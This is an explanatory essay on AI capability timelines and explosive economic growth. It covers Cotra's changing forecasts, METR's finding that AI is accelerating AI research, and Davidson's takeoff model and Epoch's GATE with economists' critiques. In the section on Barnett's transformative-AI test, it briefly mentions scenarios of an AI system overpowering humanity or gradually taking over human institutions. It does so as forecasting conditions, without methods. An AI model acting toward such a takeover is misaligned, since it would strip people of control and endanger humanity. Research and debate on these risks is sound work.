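In late 2023 Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99 percent of the jobs people then did fully remotely. She gave it in a discussion with Kokotajlo, whose median was 4 years, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median was 40. This milestone isn't defined by growth, but it resembles the virtual remote worker Cotra had in mind in 2020, which she considered more than enough to be transformative. It therefore gives a fairer comparison with the original report than the 2022 median does. Her date had still moved about 14 years earlier, even though the new milestone was at least as demanding as the original one, so a less demanding definition can't explain the whole change.

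In a later online exchange, Cotra said that her forecast was close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, but slightly slower. That put her at a 25 percent chance by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2031 or 2032. A commenter found that the 2020 model had put the chance at 5 percent by 2028 and 9 to 11 percent by 2031 or 2032, so Cotra's probabilities had risen about fivefold.

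The comparison is loose for two reasons that came up in the discussion. The 2020 dates leave out the time needed to build the system, so the fivefold figure understates the change. Greenblatt's milestone was also much weaker than transformative AI, which has the opposite effect. One participant thought the stronger milestone would add only about two years to their own median.

By October 2025 Cotra expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any task done on a computer, according to an interview with Wiblin. She also thought there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers. She gave no growth rate, but this is the closest she has come in recent years to forecasting growth.

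In the same interview, Cotra said that for growth to pass its usual 2 percent, machines would have to make more machines, a feedback loop that Davidson also describes. The loop has to include physical work, so automating AI research is only part of it. Cotra was responding to economists who doubt that growth will accelerate, because electricity, radio and computers never produced a visible jump in the statistics. They conclude that new technology keeps growth at 2 percent, and that AI will be one more example.

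In later posts for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates the two. She asks how much any industry's output would fall if all the people stopped working. Farm output today would fall by 100 percent, however good the tractors are. AI reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, even if very little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess.

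Cotra applies these tests to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything physical that AI depends on, from power plants to chip factories. She expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as people manufactured enough robots and the AIs resulting from this research learned to control them. The production milestones are closer to what explosive growth needs, but they don't measure how fast output would rise, and an AI industry that could only just keep running without people might grow slowly.

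Her main milestones, in order, are:

| When she gave it | Milestone | Forecast | Defined by growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Training transformative AI becomes affordable | Median about 2050 | Yes, through the AI's assumed effect |
| 2022 | Transformative AI, with automated AI research probably enough | Median about 2040 | In wording only |
| 2023 | AI can do 99 percent of remote jobs | Median about 2036 | No |
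| After 2023 | Greenblatt's milestone, weaker than transformative AI | Median 2031 or 2032 | No |
| October 2025 | AI beats top experts at any computer task | Early 2030s | No |
| January 2026 | AI population able to survive and grow without people | Plausibly in 5 to 10 years | No |
| January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10 percent by end of 2026 | No |

The 5-to-10-year estimate comes from *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026), which proposes the milestone to replace arguments about whether AGI already exists. Since 2022, Cotra does not appear to have given a date for growth of 20 or 30 percent.

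Cotra explains why the distinction matters in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She suggests that many people who aren't very worried about AI now expect AGI soon but expect it to take a long time to transform the physical world. To compare views, she would ask how many years of normal progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would happen in each calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work. Her question concerns what happens after the capability date, which the 2020 definition had combined with the date itself in a single forecast.

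### Scoring the short-range forecasts

Cotra's long-range dates can't be checked yet, but some of her one-year forecasts can. In December 2024 she answered a survey about AI in 2025, and she came third out of 421 participants, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Cotra's own review in Planned Obsolescence is less flattering. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2 percent to 24 percent a week after she answered. She was far too pessimistic about revenue, predicting that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's figure times 12) would reach about $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion.

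Part of the miss may come from the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion for the end of 2024. A friend of Cotra's put it nearer $6.4 billion. Her forecast was a multiple of the starting figure, so the higher one would have raised it to about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

These errors don't fit the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice. If they reflect a pattern, they are mild evidence for a shorter lag between capability and economic effect. They provide very little evidence about explosive growth, though, because revenue of $30.5 billion is about 0.03 percent of world output, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026, $110 billion, is about 0.1 percent.

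In January 2026, Cotra also gave probabilities for some extreme events by the end of the year. She put 10 percent on near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave 5 percent to AI that beats top experts in every field and 2.5 percent to a self-sufficient AI population. She expected the second and third events to happen mainly as a result of the first. Her probabilities therefore imply that if AI research were nearly fully automated during 2026, there would be up to a 50 percent chance of expert-beating AI before the year ended, and up to a 25 percent chance of a self-sufficient AI population.

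### News from 2026

Within weeks, some of the January forecasts looked too low. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete about half the time. In January the record was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

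Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. She kept her probability of automated AI research at 10 percent. Other forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress than she does, had told her it seemed high, but the new results persuaded her that it was about right. She still thought automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI remained worse than people at judging which research to pursue.

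Greenblatt moved further on similar evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30 percent. An online summary of the post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research as early 2031 and Cotra's as early 2030, which fits the rough gaps between milestones in her newsletter.

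In August, in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra checked ten of her January predictions about specific tasks. AI got a perfect score at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but it was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she found that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. She did not think this should automatically raise her odds of the extreme events, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

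The largest update came in November, when METR published an investigation of Anthropic. It found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who had not worked on the investigation, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

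Cotra answers the earlier objection that AI research depends on computing power as well as people. Capabilities improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at the same rate and the overall rate of progress doubles, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before. They have to improve 3 times as fast if they used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiple.

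Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computation for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, in the simple form:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computation)

If experimental computation is unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more help from AI each month. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally. The early critic was therefore right that a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress, but if METR is right, the gain in labour has still been large enough to matter.

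Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. She thinks the finding points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, though she does not present the extrapolation as her median forecast.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR measured how far AI is automating AI research, which sceptics of fast progress can accept. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research will lead to one that excels at everything, because that may require data from other fields that nobody has collected. Tadepalli also suspects that more computation for experiments explains part of the acceleration.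 If so, Cotra's square-root calculation, which holds that computation fixed, overstates AI's contribution.

Cotra's 2022 revision also depends on the step from automated AI research to automated science. She moved her median to 2040 largely because she expected that step to happen quickly. The Anthropic findings are evidence only that the automation of AI research has begun.

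## Models that join automation to growth: Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Cotra's 2020 model fixes in advance how fast research budgets rise and how fast computing gets cheaper, so AI progress cannot affect either. Cotra acknowledged this limitation in 2022. In Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, AI progress affects both. These models forecast capability and growth together, because more capable AI makes the economy richer and a richer economy spends more on AI.

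Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* came out in 2023. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for it, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In March 2025 Epoch AI released its own model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which borrows several of Davidson's ideas and estimates. Yet in Davidson's model AI becomes able to do all cognitive work in the early 2040s, while in GATE, on its default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027.

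### The loop in Davidson's model

Davidson's simulation starts with companies' spending on chips, hardware research and software research. This spending grows at rates that Davidson set, modestly at first and then faster once investors recognize AI's economic value. The money buys computation, which the model multiplies by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. An algorithm that halves the operations needed for a result therefore counts the same as twice as many chips.

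Effective compute determines what AI can do. Capabilities increase continuously with training compute, as Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, so AI takes over tasks gradually and there is no single moment when AGI appears. The model tracks the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could "readily" perform. By this Davidson means that fitting AI into the work would take less than a year and would pay. His central estimates, in operations using the algorithms of the early 2020s, are:

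| Share of cognitive tasks | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10^30 |
| 20 percent | 10^32 |
| 100 percent | 10^36 |

AI thus needs a 100-fold increase in effective compute to go from automating 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent, and a further 10,000-fold increase to reach 100 percent. This effective compute gap is the most important number in the model because it determines how much warning the world gets. If the gap were small, AI would go from automating few tasks to automating all of them almost at once.

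Copies of the finished system run on chips that are not being used for training, and work alongside people. They raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. They also help with hardware and software research, so each dollar buys more effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

Research feeds back more strongly when its returns are higher. According to Epoch AI, Davidson estimated from chip data for 2006 to 2022 that each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about 5.2 doublings of the computation a dollar buys. If that computation doubles every 2.5 years, cumulative research takes about 13 years to double. Human researchers can't go much faster because their number is limited. The number of AI researchers grows with effective compute, so research effort can double in months once they do a large share of the work.

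The model's median time from AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them is three years, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. Effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold in that time, or about 22-fold each year. If budgets stayed flat and prices and algorithms improved only at the rates in Cotra's simple example, each halving the cost of training every 2.5 years, the same increase would take about 17 years. The three-year estimate therefore depends on rising budgets and automated research.

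*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay describes Davidson's forecast as AI going from doing 20 percent of jobs to 100 percent in about three years, then becoming significantly superhuman within another year. But Davidson's percentages refer to cognitive tasks, which is a weaker condition, because an AI that could do every cognitive task would still need robots to replace a plumber.

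People quote two dates from Davidson's report for when AI becomes able to do all cognitive tasks. The first, about 2040, comes from a single run of the model with every input at Davidson's best guess. The second, 2043, is the median of many runs with inputs drawn from ranges that reflect his uncertainty. The median can be later than the best-guess date because several inputs are uncertain and some could cause long delays. A 2025 re-run with newer measurements of AI progress has since produced other dates.

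### How GATE turns computation into output

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, keep Davidson's loop but put it inside a standard model of economic growth. Their simulation starts in 2025, when the largest training run used about 5 × 10^25 operations and, by assumption, machines already did 10 percent of all tasks. Nothing more becomes automatable until effective training compute (C) reaches about 10^30.6. After that, with the default settings:

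share of tasks automated = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

Each tenfold increase in C therefore adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5. The endpoint comes from Cotra's brain-based estimates, and the idea of the gap comes from Davidson. If Cotra's estimates are far off, both models share the error, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

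The starting point of 10^30.6 rests mostly on judgement. Other researchers had suggested that AI might automate a substantial share of work within a decade, and current trends would multiply training compute by about 10^5 in that time, which gives roughly 10^30.5. By the paper's own account, the evidence for this is weak.

In GATE, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer on each task. Running it 100,000 times longer has the same effect as about 300 times more training. A training run of 10^34 operations could therefore be enough to automate the hardest tasks, though running the AI would then take an enormous amount of computation.

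In GATE, "digital workers" perform the automated tasks. The number of digital workers on a task is the computation assigned to it divided by the computation needed to match one person. That requirement ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, based on early programs that read printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, somewhat more than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. With 2025 software, one digital worker for the hardest task would need about 30 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $1 million. Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to 10,000, GATE's default limit on software improvement.

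Output depends on labour and capital:

output = constant × (effective labour)^0.65 × capital^0.35

To get effective labour, GATE combines the workers on every task, human and digital:

effective labour = [average over tasks of (workers on the task)^−0.65]^(−1/0.65)

Because the power is negative, the average depends mostly on the tasks with the fewest workers. If nine tasks have a billion workers each and one has a hundred, the average depends almost entirely on the one with a hundred. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily abundance in one task makes up for scarcity in another. GATE's is about 0.61, and any value below one means that scarce tasks limit how much the others can add to output. The Baumol effect is this tendency for the least automated work to limit the whole economy.

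A short calculation shows how tight the limit is. Suppose digital workers are unlimited on every automated task, people move freely into the others, and capital stays fixed. If f is the share of tasks automated, output can rise to at most this multiple of its 2025 level:

(0.9 / (1 − f))^1.65

| Tasks automated | Most that output can reach |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.5 times |
| 50 percent | 2.6 times |
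| 70 percent | 6.1 times |
| 90 percent | 38 times |
| 100 percent | no limit |

Automating 30 percent of tasks raises output by as much as a little over two years of growth at 20 percent a year. Fast growth therefore depends less on how much AI has automated than on how quickly it automates more. If new capital is ignored, 20 percent growth requires AI to take over about 8 percentage points of tasks a year when it already does 30 percent of them, but only about 2 points a year when it does 80 percent. As tasks are automated, people move into the remaining ones, which are the bottleneck, and each further step of automation raises output more when fewer tasks remain.

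### Research, chips and investors who see the future

Hardware and software improve in GATE according to the same rule:

rate of improvement = θ × (efficiency so far)^−φ × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ fits the rule to recent progress. The exponent φ makes each advance harder than the last, and λ accounts for crowding when more money is spent on the same ideas. GATE sets λ at 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Progress also slows as hardware and software approach fixed limits.

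Dividing λ by φ gives the returns to research. Progress can accelerate as investment grows if the returns are above 1, but it slows despite rising budgets if they are below 1. Epoch AI's documentation lists returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The exponents in the *GATE* paper imply 1.8 and 0.44, because the paper lowers λ to allow for the rising price of research but leaves φ unadjusted. The software figure is therefore above 1 in the documentation and below 1 in the paper, which could matter a good deal for how fast the loop runs. The documentation also lists the returns to research among the settings that affect the results most.

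Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive, because factories take about two years to build and depend on machines that few companies make. With GATE's defaults, increasing the stock by 50% within a year costs almost four times the normal price of the added chips, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. When spending is very high, spending a hundred times as much buys only about three times as many new chips. Almost a third of the stock also wears out each year.

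In GATE, a single imaginary planner, rather than companies or banks, divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research to make people as well off as possible over time. People value consumption less the later it comes and the richer they already are. By default, the planner knows exactly how much computation each task needs and that AI will eventually do every task.

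GATE's planner therefore invests long before AI generates any revenue. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and machines that did all their work could produce at least that much value, so bringing full automation forward by even one year is worth a great deal. The investors in Davidson's model instead respond to what AI has already been shown to do.

### The default path and what happened

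Epoch published the year-by-year path mainly as interactive charts. The main results that it and its critics have put into words are:

| Year or stage | Result with default settings |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI investment of $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output |
| 2027 | World output grows by 23 percent |
| AI can do 30 percent of tasks | Growth can exceed 20 percent |
| AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks | Growth passes 30 percent |
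| About 2035 to 2040 | AI can do all tasks |

The first four rows come from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), and the last comes from two economists who tried the model on a podcast. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), had given slightly lower figures for early investment, 20 percent of output or nearly $20 trillion a year. It described growth during automation as 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent.

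Growth of 23 percent in 2027 suggests that AI could by then do about 30 percent of all tasks. Under GATE's automation formula, the largest training run would need roughly 5,000 times as much effective compute as in 2025, even if the AI thinks for as long as the model allows. At current trends, that increase would take more than seven years. GATE's planner can achieve it sooner because it can assign any share of the world's AI computing to a single continuous training run. At the start of the simulation, the computing available each year for running AI is about 200 times what the largest training run had used, so switching it to training provides much of the increase. Real companies have less freedom to do this because they compete for chips and have customers to serve.

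The world economy has not followed this path. Growth stayed near 3 percent in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are similar. To match the default run in 2027, growth would have to rise at least sevenfold within a year.

The gap in investment is even larger. Epoch estimated that the world spent about $200 billion on AI computing in 2024, less than 0.2 percent of output. Even ten times that amount would be only 8 percent of the model's recommended investment of $25 trillion for 2025. OpenAI's Stargate project, a commitment of $500 billion over several years, equals 2 percent of that recommended investment.

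These misses are strong evidence against the planner as a description of how people invest. They are weaker evidence against GATE's other claim, that growth would be very fast if AI could do a third of all tasks, because the world has not made the investments that were supposed to make AI that capable. Epoch AI explains that GATE's opening figures can differ greatly from those of the real economy because the program searches for the best possible investments from the first year onwards.

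Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors might pass up such enormous gains because companies might capture only a small part of the benefits, or might fear regulation and heavy taxes. Adding some of these frictions lowers the recommended investment only to about 15 percent of output. They regard the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but concede that investors may see faults in the model that its authors can't. The possibility that the model is flawed deserves more weight than they give it, because investors who disagree about whether AI can do everyone's job have good reason to spend far less than a planner who is certain of it.

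### What Epoch says the model is for

Potlogea and Ho call the 23 percent figure extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI states that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not the organisation's own views. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes GATE as a framework for exploring how automation could affect the economy. Erdil, who started the project, estimated in 2023 that the automation of remote jobs was 40 years away.

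GATE also becomes unreliable towards the end of automation, when its growth rates are highest. In the model, more training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more human tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do all of them. In reality, a better AI might do things that no person can. Some results may also arise only because the search for the best plan got stuck on a poor one. Epoch AI has advised users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and check whether it persists.

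Building GATE led Potlogea and Ho to believe that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought, because bottlenecks restrained growth in the model less than they had expected. They changed their view by working out more fully what a set of economic assumptions implies, not from new evidence about AI, so the revision is only as persuasive as those assumptions. They find it hard to justify a probability below 1 percent or above 99 percent for growth of more than 30 percent a year this century.

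### Two reviews by economists

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, recommended publishing it, and said a leading journal might accept it. He especially liked that it separates hardware from software, because a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip helps only those who buy it. He knew of no earlier growth model that captured this difference. He also praised the paper's treatment of bottlenecks, which he thought many technology leaders fail to take seriously.

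Golub's main concern was that GATE uses one constant number to represent the relationship between human and machine work. AI that handles routine work today makes an experienced professional more productive, but later AI might supervise that professional or take the job. Golub thought that letting the relationship change over time, or differ between industries, could alter many of the model's main results. He also wanted the authors to consider the new tasks that automation creates, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed.

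The GATE paper acknowledges both omissions and says that including new tasks would have made the model much harder to compute. New tasks matter more than this explanation suggests, because if people kept finding work that AI could not yet do, the share of tasks automated might never reach 100 percent, in which case the limits on output in GATE would never disappear.

Golub also objected to the phrase "accumulating labour", because a running copy of an AI system exists only while someone needs it, whereas algorithms and chips build up over time. The *GATE* paper calls the phrase a metaphor, meant to stress that AI, unlike any earlier machine, could eventually replace every kind of human labour. The disagreement is mostly about words, since output can buy the input under either description, as Davidson's 2021 argument requires.

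In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their minds. Benzell argued that even if AGI arrived the next day, it could quickly take over only work that people can do remotely, perhaps a quarter of the total. Automating the rest, he argued, would require replacing much of the world's physical equipment, which would take more than two years. Both thought very powerful AI quite likely but doubted that it could raise measured output so soon.

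They also found it hard to make the model produce slow growth. Even at the most pessimistic settings that Epoch's website allowed, Benzell got 10 percent growth in 2030. This is a serious defect in a tool for comparing scenarios, because the case that most economists expect is missing. Users can cap the share of tasks that AI can ever do, but according to Epoch's documentation, the path leading up to the cap usually looks similar if the cap is high enough.

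Fradkin called the shape of the automation curve "kind of made up". When he narrowed the range of computation over which automation happens, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number nobody can measure affected the result so much. The paper largely acknowledges that the number is uncertain, but a one-year delay is small compared with the gap between GATE and the real economy.

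Benzell objected to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, because nobody knows how easily trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus. He thought most pairs were probably easy to substitute, but that a minority of essential tasks would limit total output, so users should choose an elasticity below the average. Epoch took its value from the middle of a range of economy-wide estimates, which may be a poor guide to the few tasks that matter most.

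Benzell's strongest objection was that GATE has one planner decide saving for everybody. Full automation in the model shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments can also change how much a country saves by running deficits. A single planner can't represent either effect. A year earlier, Benzell had advised Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate themselves, and still thought that was the better choice. It would have made it easy to start the simulation from actual investment levels.

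Some of their criticism implied that GATE underestimates growth. AI in GATE invents nothing outside chips and software, so factories, medicines and materials stay as good as they were in 2025. The paper acknowledges that including other inventions would speed up growth. It leaves them out partly because growth would then often accelerate towards infinity, and a planner who adds up everyone's future consumption can't choose between infinite totals.

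Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE is criticised from both sides. Sceptics say it leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers find it far too cautious because AI in the model can't rapidly improve itself unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates. Potlogea and Ho take this as a reason for moderate confidence. But the objections don't cancel out for the near term, because the need for robots, retraining and new factories would delay growth in the next few years, while new inventions and self-improving AI would mostly raise it later. Both groups could be right, in which case growth would start later than GATE predicts but eventually be faster.

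### Where the two models part

| Assumption | Davidson | GATE | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Cognitive tasks | All tasks, including physical ones | Definition |
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36 | 10^36.5, or about 10^34 if the AI thinks for longer | Technical |
| Going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks | Four factors of ten | About 5.3 factors of ten | Technical |
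| How AI speeds up AI research | AI does part of the research | A richer economy funds more research | Partly technical, partly economic |
| Investment | Rises at set rates, faster after investors wake up | Chosen by a planner who knows the future | Economic |
| Unlimited machine labour with fixed capital | Raises output about fourfold | No limit once AI can do every task | Economic |

The technical differences between the models partly offset each other. The computing requirements of GATE's tasks span a wider range, which slows automation, but letting the AI think for longer allows it to automate the hardest tasks sooner. Leaving AI out of the research workforce also makes GATE slower. These differences do not explain why GATE's growth surge comes in 2027, while AI in Davidson's model does not master all cognitive work until the early 2040s.

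Investment explains much more of the difference between the two models. In Davidson's model, companies start from actual spending and increase it over the years, whereas GATE's planner raises spending more than a hundredfold at the start. If GATE used Davidson's budgets, automation would come later even with GATE's technical assumptions unchanged.

How each model treats physical work matters most for the lag between AI capability and growth. Davidson's fourfold limit holds until buildings and equipment catch up with machine thinking. GATE passes the same level, without any new capital, when AI can do about 61 percent of tasks. It assumes that digital workers can do physical tasks with computation alone, so bricklaying needs no robot. The launch announcement lists this assumption among the reasons for the model's unrealistic predictions. If robots take a long time to build, the lag should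 be longer than GATE shows, however quickly AI learns to do the tasks.

Epoch said at the launch of GATE that it would fix the more important limitations and publish a detailed analysis of the results. In late November 2026, GATE's documentation still described a simulation that starts in 2025, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest training run, and Epoch was still promising there to study which settings matter most. The default growth figure for 2027 therefore does not reflect almost two years of evidence about what AI can do and what companies are willing to spend on it.

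## Forecasters who expect growth to come long after capability

In March 2025, the month Epoch AI released GATE, Erdil and his colleague Barnett compared forecasts on a podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Erdil gave a median of about 35 years until growth reached even 5 percent a year, while Barnett put it at 10 to 15 years.

Both accept the main argument for explosive growth, that output could buy more workers once AI can replace human labour. They argue for late dates because several slow changes are also needed. Much of the world's work is physical, so somebody has to build robots and the chips to run them. Governments may restrict AI that takes people's jobs. AI may also improve more slowly at the skills most jobs need, such as carrying out a long plan and changing it when something goes wrong, than at mathematics and programming. Slow progress in those skills would delay the capability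 date, while the time needed to build robots and restrictions on AI would mostly lengthen the lag between capability and growth.

### Barnett's move to the 2040s

Barnett once forecast growth of 30 percent for late in this century. One of his main reasons was economists' finding that technologies such as computers can take decades to affect productivity after people first see their potential. He also expected regulation to delay transformative AI by about 20 years.

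In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Barnett moved his median to 2047. He had built his own timelines model and noticed that almost everyone who didn't already expect AI soon was moving to earlier dates. Even after allowing for a bandwagon effect, he thought he should move substantially too. He also cut the delay he expected from regulation to between 3 and 10 years, which alone moved his forecast 10 to 17 years earlier. He made that cut after reflecting on how governments behave, without new evidence about AI.

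Some readers asked why Barnett forecast growth when the danger from AI might come first. He agreed that the danger was probably more important to forecast. But he argued that if AI took over human institutions gradually, nobody could name the date when people lost control, while a growth forecast at least gives a date that people can check.

### A test with three conditions

Barnett set out his reasoning more fully in May 2023 in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. The essay dates transformative AI to the first year after 2022 in which any one of these happens:

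- GWP exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak.
- World primary energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak.
- Fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive.

Barnett added the energy condition in case AI transforms the world but GDP statistics badly mismeasure the change. Korinek's island of AIs, whose rapid growth barely shows up in human GDP, would probably meet this condition. The population condition covers a catastrophe in which one AI system overpowers humanity. Output might then never rise, but it would be odd to say that AI had not been transformative. Barnett thought such a sudden takeover was less than 20 percent likely.

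Any one condition is enough to meet the test, so a person's forecast for the test can't be later than their forecast for growth. Someone who expected human extinction in 2035 would give an early date for the test but expect no explosive growth.

### From 2032 to 2045

Barnett used what he calls the Direct Approach to estimate how much training a transformative model needs. It assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's papers from a mathematician's, the AI is at least as competent as the mathematician. Models trained with more computation write text that is harder to distinguish from human text, so a judge has to read more of it to tell the two apart. A forecaster can use published measurements of how model error falls with scale to calculate how quickly the required amount of reading grows.

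Barnett concluded that a model trained with under 10^35 operations, using 2022 algorithms, could probably write text longer than a typical scientific paper that is indistinguishable from a person's. He treated this as a rough upper limit, because developers may find methods that need less computation than imitating people, and centred his estimate on 10^32. In Davidson's model, AI trained with 10^32 operations can do only 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Barnett's late date therefore doesn't come from thinking that transformative AI is especially hard to train.

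Barnett explained the date more exactly in a reply to a reader. Davidson's model gave 2032 as the median year for growth above 30 percent when the requirement was set at 10^33 operations. Barnett added about four years because robots were still unimpressive, which gives 2036. This roughly matches the essay's forecast that transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years (by 2038) without substantial regulation, coordinated delay, great-power war or global depression.

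After allowing for all of those and the chance that his model was wrong, Barnett gave an overall median of 20 to 30 years in the essay's first version and "more like 20" in the current one, with 2045 as the exact year. He expected substantial regulation but did not say how much of the extra time it accounted for. The 3 to 10 years he had suggested in 2022 could explain the whole gap between 2038 and 2045.

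Barnett's distribution peaks in 2029 but includes a 22 percent chance that none of the three conditions is met before 2100. He nearly ruled out the first four years, partly because there were too few chips. In 2023 all the world's AI hardware could perform at most about 10^22 operations a second. Even with perfect software as efficient as a brain, that would have supplied the equivalent of about 10 million workers, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion.

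Barnett's probability for the years before 2030 later rose from 2 percent to 5 percent and then to 18 percent. He said most of the increase came from correcting the curve he had drawn, not from a change of mind. Metaculus's sliders made it hard to keep the probability very low until 2026 and then raise it quickly. His first curve had put too little probability on 2027 to 2035, and the new one put more on the years before 2027 than he thought realistic.

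### What turns a trained system into growth?

One reader objected that the framework leaves out how a trained system would raise output. Its inputs are the computation required, spending, hardware prices and algorithms. The reader pointed out that automation has historically spread smoothly, and doubted that matching the brain's computing power would indicate when growth would change.

Barnett replied that past inventions usually improved one narrow kind of work, whereas companies could cheaply adapt a sufficiently capable general model to almost any job, so it could replace labour in nearly every field at once. He expected this to raise growth much as a growing population once did. But he had some sympathy for the view that AI would spread field by field like older technologies, and gave it as one reason for his forecast's long tail. His reply gives a reason to expect a short lag, but it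 does not resolve the reader's main complaint, because the framework still does not estimate the lag.

By 2025, Barnett was 70 to 80 percent sure that growth would exceed 30 percent a year if AI matched people at everything and needed only about as much computing power as a brain. If that probability is 75 percent and growth follows at once, the chance of explosive growth by a given year reaches 50 percent only when the chance of capable AI reaches 67 percent, which may be years after the median date for capable AI. Barnett's medians were 10 to 15 years for capable AI, possibly less, and about 20 years or slightly more for 30 percent growth. Part of that gap reflects the possibility that growth never becomes explosive, so the full gap is not the time he expects the economy to take to respond.

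Barnett has kept his forecast date for explosive growth near 2045 since 2022, except in 2025, when he used a narrower definition. He made his large revision before this period, when he changed both his capability date and the lag he expected between capability and growth.

### Erdil's 40 years

Erdil's date is late for a different reason. He expected the capability itself to take decades. In *AI Timelines*, published in November 2023, he gave a median of 40 years for AI able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, while Cotra gave 13 years and Kokotajlo gave 4. These are forecasts of capability because they count jobs that AI could do, even if no one has automated them yet.

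Kokotajlo thought developers could do almost all the training on short tasks and add a little practice on long ones. He expected AI engineers to then speed up research inside the AI companies well before other businesses had adopted them. Cotra found this plausible but expected that making the systems reliable would take more work. AI products in 2023 were about as good as she had expected them to be in 2021.

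Erdil gave even odds that a model like Davidson's captured all or most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to such AI and would expect it to take much longer. This explains much of the 27-year gap between their forecasts. Because Erdil put half his probability on dates that were mostly many decades away, his overall median fell close to the latest dates in the other half.

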